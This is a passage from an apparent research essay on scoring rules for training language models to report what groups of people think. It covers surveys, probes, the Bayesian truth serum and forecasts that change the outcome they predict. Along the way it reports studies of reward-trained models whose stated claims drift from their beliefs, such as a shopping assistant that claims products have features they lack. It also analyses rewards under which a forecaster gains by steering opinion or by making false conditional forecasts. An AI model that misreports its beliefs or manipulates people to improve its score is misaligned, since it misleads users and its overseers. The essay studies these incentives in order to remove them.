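Comparisons like these favor the probe, because it is trained on survey answers and the model's output isn't. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) measured how much this matters in Mistral-7B. A probe on a single attention head came 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's answers did. Robbani then added a baseline that ignores the group and predicts the average of other groups' real answers to the same question. For groups defined by age and party, the baseline came closest to the survey, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the probe and 0.300 for the model's answers.

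The probes were also no better than the model at identifying which groups agree more with a given statement. Correlations with the true order of the groups were between −0.05 and 0.07 for the probes and between 0.06 and 0.11 for the model's answers. Even with sampling error, correlations of at least 0.81 were possible. The probes' advantage therefore came from predicting how people in general answer each question, not from hidden knowledge about particular groups.

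Averaged over hundreds of questions, though, Mistral-7B does represent fairly well how groups differ. Robbani compared the distances between groups inside the model with the distances between their survey answers and found correlations of up to 0.63. The model makes little use of this information in its predictions. Naming the right group in the prompt instead of a different one reduced its prediction error by about 0.004, out of a total of about 0.37.

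Robbani tested the link directly by copying internal activity from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, one layer at a time, and checking whether the answers moved toward the first group's. The effect was clearest for groups defined by race and ideology, where the map is among the weakest, and no effect remained significant after the statistical corrections for groups defined by age and party, where the map is best.

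This is the most direct evidence against the fourth premise, but it comes from one model with no training on surveys. Changing a single layer could also miss information that several layers share. Training on a group's real distribution might lead the model to use the map when it answers. Robbani suspects that ordinary fine-tuning instead teaches the model a separate mapping that works only for the survey it trained on, and presents this as a hypothesis to test.

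### A distorted report or a degraded estimate

Suppose a trainer rewards low total variation, and a policy whose mean belief was 36% now reports 20%. The policy may still represent the 36% but have learned to report a different number, so that only the report is distorted. Or training may have overwritten the information behind the 36%, degrading the estimate itself. A developer may be able to correct a distorted report afterwards, but a degraded estimate also harms every other use of the model's knowledge about the group.

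An improper distance doesn't clearly favour either outcome. To report the median, the policy must retain some information about which shares are likely. But the median stays at 20% whether the second possibility is 60% or 95% agreement, so the reward does nothing to preserve the information that distinguishes a mean of 36% from one of 50%.

The easiest test is to ask in another format. If the trained model states 20% but still says "agree" about 36% of the time when it plays a respondent, it has kept its estimate. If both figures have fallen, the distortion may only have spread from one format to the other. Researchers can then fit one probe to the model before training and another after, using the same survey data. If both probes predict new questions equally well, and better than a baseline that ignores the group, the trained model still contains the information about group opinion.

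Researchers can also try to work backwards from the report, but whether this is possible depends on the reward. With squared Hellinger distance and one respondent per question, a policy with mean belief p does best to report

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

Each report comes from exactly one belief, so a report of 24% corresponds to a mean belief of 36%. But with total variation and one respondent, every belief below 50% leads to a report of 0%, so no correction can recover the belief from the report. Failing to recover the mean from the reports therefore doesn't prove that the model's estimate has degraded.

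A correction may raise the score without recovering what the model has learned. In the study by Kambhatla and colleagues, some corrected reports probably gave every option an equal share, regardless of what the model had reported.

There is evidence that forecasting models' reports distort what the models have learned. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to predict events and state its confidence. When it stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe that used the model's internal activity to predict whether each answer was right. Both methods gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time, so they were equally good at separating right answers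 from wrong ones.

So the stated confidence was as informative as the probe's estimate but on the wrong scale, as one would expect from a distorted report. The probe, however, was trained on the outcomes of past forecasts, which may be why its estimates were on the right scale. These figures also describe the model only after reinforcement learning, so they don't show that the reward caused the distortion.

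GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model, also lost information when it stated its confidence. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence did, even after the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning gave away a probability. Results were mixed for a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence in its answers to maths problems. On new problems, a probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other measure, but the model's stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error after a statistical correction (0.125 against 0.143).

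Reading a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for these tests. When Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article from the forecaster's prompt, its stated probability moved by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of them, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A probe's output still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those cases.

Liang and colleagues compared a version of Llama-3-8B before and after developers trained it on human feedback to satisfy its users. The model acts as a shopping assistant, and the table shows how often it claimed that a product had the feature the user wanted.

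| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues compared these claims with the model's multiple-choice answers about the same features. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between the model's claims and its beliefs, rather than confusing it about the truth. The reward was for something other than accuracy, and it distorted the model's reports. The result shows that reinforcement learning can separate what a model says from what it represents. It doesn't show that a total variation reward would do so, because a reward for matching a survey conflicts less with telling the truth.

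The Bullshit Index would be a poor way to detect the subtler distortion. It is 1 minus the absolute correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims, and it rose by 0.285 after training. If researchers applied the same idea to survey reports, a policy that reports medians could look almost perfectly honest, because medians usually rise and fall with means. Researchers would also have to compare the levels of the beliefs and the reports.

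The experiment with an invented town would make the two outcomes easier to tell apart, because researchers would know what the model had learned. They could train two copies to state percentages, rewarding one using total variation and the other using squared distance, and then ask each copy to answer as a random resident. Neither copy would have trained on that format, so a general weakness at playing respondents should affect both alike. If both copies say "agree" equally often, the first copy's report of 20% is a distortion. If the first copy says "agree" less often, a probe could show whether it still contains the estimate of 36%.

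## When the survey is biased, missing or changed by the report

Under a strictly proper reward, a policy does best by reporting its mean belief about whatever the trainer scores the report against. If that is a survey that misses some people or records answers respondents don't mean, the policy does best by forecasting the survey's results rather than describing the group's opinion.

### Non-response, missing weights and insincere answers

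In the running example (20% agreement with probability 0.6, 60% with probability 0.4), suppose people who agree are half as likely to take part in the survey as people who disagree. If 20% of the group agrees, 11.1% of respondents do, and if 60% agrees, 42.9% of respondents do. Under squared distance or forward KL, the best report is the probability-weighted average of these figures, 23.8%.

The table also shows two other faults. In the third row, half the group is young but only a quarter of the respondents are, and agreement is 20 points higher among the young than among the rest.

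| Survey | "Agree" answers if 20% agree | "Agree" answers if 60% agree | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, sincere answers | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| People who agree respond half as often | 11.1% | 42.9% | 23.8% |
| Too few young people, no weights | 15% | 55% | 31% |
| A quarter of those who agree say "disagree" | 15% | 45% | 27% |

Unlike random sampling error, these faults don't shrink as the survey grows. The policy can also learn to reproduce them without representing what causes them. If the surveys on many similar questions average 23.8% agreement, training moves the policy's reports to that figure, and a plot of those reports against the same surveys will show perfect calibration.

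Weighting the responses can correct the third row. If each young respondent counts twice and each of the others counts two-thirds, the target is again 20% or 60%. If the trainer uses unweighted targets, as Ma and colleagues do, a developer can ask the model about young people and everyone else separately, which gives mean beliefs of 46% and 26%, and average the two in proportion to the groups' real sizes. This works only if the young people who respond are typical of young people. Neither method helps when people are less likely to respond because they agree, or when they hide their agreement.

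A trainer who knows the response rates should correct the survey results before scoring the model's report. Counting each "agree" twice restores the right targets in the second row. Applying the same correction to the report afterward turns 23.8% into 38.5% instead of the correct 36%, because the correction isn't linear and the report is an average over two possible surveys.

A model may also have other information that offsets a survey's bias. Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, using a German election study. They trained Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters to predict how people voted in 2017 from traits such as age, income and political views. Each training set included only one kind of respondent (students, residents of the state of Thuringia, or the unemployed), while the test set was a random fifth of all respondents.

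Every method did worse with biased training data. After training on students alone, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models still came closer to the overall vote shares than untrained models or conventional statistical classifiers, so they had evidently combined the students' answers with earlier knowledge. When trained on data from Thuringia, they made much the same mistakes as the classifiers, overestimating the Christian Democrats and underestimating the Greens. When the training data came from the unemployed, who were 2% of participants, an untrained GPT-4o did best. Earlier knowledge can therefore correct some of the bias in a target, but a developer can't rely on it. These tests also provide little evidence about people who refuse to take part, since everyone in the data had agreed to an interview.

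### Forecasting the survey or describing the group

Whether a report of 23.8% is dishonest depends on the question and on what other information the policy has. If the question is what share of the group agrees, and the policy's information about the group supports 36%, the report contradicts its belief. But a policy trained only on biased surveys of the group may have no other estimate, in which case its report is honest but wrong.

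The developer can remove the conflict by asking for the quantity the reward measures: "Of the people who answered this survey, what share chose 'agree', before weighting?" The best report is still 23.8%, but it now truthfully states the policy's expectation. This follows Gneiting's advice to name the quantity and score the report with a rule that matches it.

The new wording suits a researcher who wants to predict the result of a planned survey. It is less useful to a developer building an AI system that should reflect what a group thinks, because the developer still needs the 36%. The developer can ask for it in a second question, but the accuracy of that answer doesn't affect the policy's reward, and the policy may give the survey figure again because it was trained to do so.

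Elections offer a way to train on both questions. The trainer could use the survey to score forecasts of how respondents say they voted, and the official count to score forecasts of how the electorate voted. A model trained on many such pairs would be rewarded for treating the two wordings differently. It is an open question whether it would still do so for opinions that no official count records.

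### The Bayesian truth serum

When people may hide what they think, the trainer has no true histogram to use in correcting the survey. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring method for this case, the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require anyone to know which answers are sincere. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of respondents will choose each option.

Let x̄ⱼ be the share who chose option j and ȳⱼ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that option. A respondent who chose option k and predicted the shares y earns

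ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ),

where α is a positive weight. The second part pays for the prediction with the log score, written as minus the forward KL divergence from the observed shares to the predicted ones. The first part pays for the answer, and it is positive when the answer is more common than people predicted.

Prelec proved that truthful answers and predictions are an equilibrium when the number of respondents is large, meaning that nobody can expect a higher score by deviating if everyone else is truthful. The proof assumes that respondents maximise their expected scores, start from the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided, and treat their own opinions as evidence about everyone else's. It also assumes that people with different opinions draw different conclusions about how opinion is divided. The scorer doesn't have to know the shared starting beliefs.

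Suppose the members of the group start with the beliefs in the running example. Someone who agrees raises the probability of the 60% possibility from 0.4 to 0.67 and predicts 46.7% agreement. Someone who disagrees lowers it to 0.25 and predicts 30%. If everyone is truthful, the two answers earn these amounts from the first part of the score:

| Answer | If 60% agree | If 20% agree |
|---|---|---|
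| "Agree" | 0.43 | −0.49 |
| "Disagree" | −0.40 | 0.19 |

A respondent who agrees expects a score of 0.12 for answering "agree" and −0.20 for answering "disagree". A respondent who disagrees expects 0.04 for answering "disagree" and −0.26 for answering "agree". Both expect to score higher by answering truthfully, because each thinks other people underestimate how common the respondent's own opinion is.

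Truth-telling isn't the only equilibrium. If all respondents reversed their answers and predictions, their scores wouldn't change. If everyone gave the same answer and predicted that everyone else would too, they would all score zero. The method also doesn't correct for people who never respond.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method on people, mainly with recognition questions. Lehmann's (2024) review of truth serums concludes that they need more such tests, which are hard to run because most of the mechanisms are too complex to explain easily to participants.

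### Truth serums for language models

A language model can supply all the respondents itself. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the truth serum as a GRPO reward to stop models from giving in to users who assert something false. For each true-or-false question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a predicted percentage, and the trainer scored them against one another. Samples from a single model automatically meet the truth serum's assumption that respondents share the same starting beliefs, which is doubtful for people.

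In SmolLM3-3B, the share of answers that changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the reward never used the correct answers. The results on four other models were weaker. Among those, only Phi-3 had a significant drop, with one of two prompts and a checkpoint the researchers picked by hand.

The theory explains only some of these results. As it predicts, training on the first part of the score alone failed, and the model ended up giving the same answer to everything. But training on the prediction part alone worked nearly as well as the full score, even though that part doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues say their analysis can't explain this. They prove that a sincere answer has a higher expected reward when the batch is large, but not that GRPO converges to sincere answers.

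The method has a more basic problem when used to report group opinion. The prompt asks what percentage of people would answer "true", but the reward compares the prediction with the model's own 64 answers. If the model is sure that a statement is true but believes that 36% of people would say so, it earns the highest reward by predicting close to 100%. Mytsyk and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation. It matters little if the aim is to reduce flattery, but the method can't replace a survey because the reward doesn't depend on what any person thinks.

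A related method, peer prediction, can use several models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) reward an answer for how much it helps a separate model, the expert, predict another model's answer. Training with this reward restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when it was trained to deceive, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. Their basic theorem assumes that all the models start from the same beliefs. A second theorem allows these beliefs to differ and shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium, provided that the beliefs all come from one population and there are many models and experts. This reward, too, depends only on the models' answers, so it can't correct an error that all the models share about a group.

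### When the report changes opinion

Scoring rules assume that the forecaster can't influence the outcome. A published figure for public opinion may break that assumption if people join what looks like the majority or rally to what looks like the losing side. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what proper rules reward in such cases.

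They call a report honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the report is out. Let f(r) be the share who will agree after the policy reports r. An honest report is a fixed point, where f(r) = r, and at least one exists if f is continuous. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only fixed point isn't the report with the highest expected score. They also prove that under fairly mild conditions, the report with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

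To see why, suppose there are two options and opinion follows the report in a straight line:

f(r) = 0.36 + α(r − 0.36).

Here α is the strength of the influence, not the weight in the truth serum. If the policy reports 36%, opinion stays at 36%. If α is 0.4, each point that the report drops below 36% lowers agreement by 0.4 points. The trainer then asks one random member and penalises the squared gap between the report and the answer. The expected penalty is

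(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r)).

The first term is the squared error of the report, and the second measures how divided the group is. Normally the policy can affect only the first term. When its report can influence the group, it can also lower the second by pushing members towards agreement.

| Influence (α) | Best report | Resulting agreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 34.3% | 35.8% | 1.6 points |
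| 0.2 | 31.3% | 35.1% | 3.7 points |
| 0.4 | 8% | 24.8% | 16.8 points |
| 0.8 | 0% | 7.2% | 7.2 points |

When α is 0.4, the expected penalty is 0.230 for the honest report and 0.215 for the report of 8%. The 8% report has the lower penalty despite its large error because a more united group is easier to predict. If people react against the report, with α at −0.2, the best report is 38%, which lowers agreement to 35.6%.

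Most published estimates probably have little influence, which keeps the error small. The problem remains with more options. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influence, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best report was on average a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the distribution it produced. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation.

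### Removing the incentive to steer

Oesterheld and colleagues show that when there are only two options, a scoring rule can make the error as small as the trainer likes, if the report's influence has a known limit. But such a rule makes the stakes very uneven. A human forecaster might have to earn millions of dollars for accurate forecasts near 67% and a few cents for accurate forecasts near 50%. They also prove that no proper scoring rule can do this with three or more options.

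Distance-matching rewards have an advantage here. If the trainer surveys the whole group after publication and compares the result with the report, the squared gap is (r − f(r))², which is zero at the honest report. With k random respondents, the disagreement term remains but is divided by k. When α is 0.4, surveying 100 people instead of one moves the best report from 8% to 35.8%.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show how to remove the rest. If p̂ is the share of n respondents who agree, the trainer scores the report with

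(p̂ − r)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term is the fair Brier score's correction, applied to respondents instead of sampled answers, so for any n of at least two, the result equals the report's squared error on average. On an ordinary survey the correction would not change the incentive, but it matters once the policy can influence the respondents' answers. Forward KL and cross-entropy also stop being interchangeable then, because cross-entropy includes a term for how divided the respondents are, which the policy can lower by steering them.

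This correction assumes that the policy can predict exactly how opinion will respond to its report. If its prediction is uncertain, the expected penalty also includes the variance of the share who will agree, so a report that made that share more predictable would still earn a higher reward.

A simpler remedy is to train only on surveys that people answered before the report existed. The policy's outputs can't change those answers, so it isn't rewarded for steering opinion. Its report may still be out of date once people have read it, but the developer can survey them again and retrain. Suppose α is 0.4 and the first report is 20%. Agreement becomes 29.6%, the retrained model reports that, and the following rounds give 33.4% and 35.0%, approaching the fixed point of 36%. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend procedures of this kind, which hold the outcome fixed while choosing the report. They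 also mention earlier proposals to have an AI system predict what would happen in a world that its prediction can't influence.

Sometimes no fixed point exists. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents those cases. If the government acts exactly when the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by making two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, if the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision.

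Conditional forecasts bring back the incentive to steer, this time by influencing which option is chosen. Suppose a campaign asks how likely each of two slogans is to win over a typical voter, and will use the better one. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports these honestly, the campaign picks the first slogan and the forecaster's expected squared-error penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the first slogan has only a 20% chance, the campaign picks the second and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The false claim is never tested, because the first slogan is never used. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes rewarding two or more forecasters for being more accurate than each other, and proves that zero-sum competition removes the incentive to influence the choice. In a toy environment, models trained this way didn't learn to steer.

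Even honest reports can shape opinion if there are several fixed points, meaning forecasts that would come true if published. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. Under the squared penalty, 10% and 90% have the same expected penalty, 0.09, so the reward gives the system no reason to prefer 10%, even though that forecast makes a run less likely. Repeated retraining would settle at 10% if the first forecast was below 60%, and at 90% if it was above.
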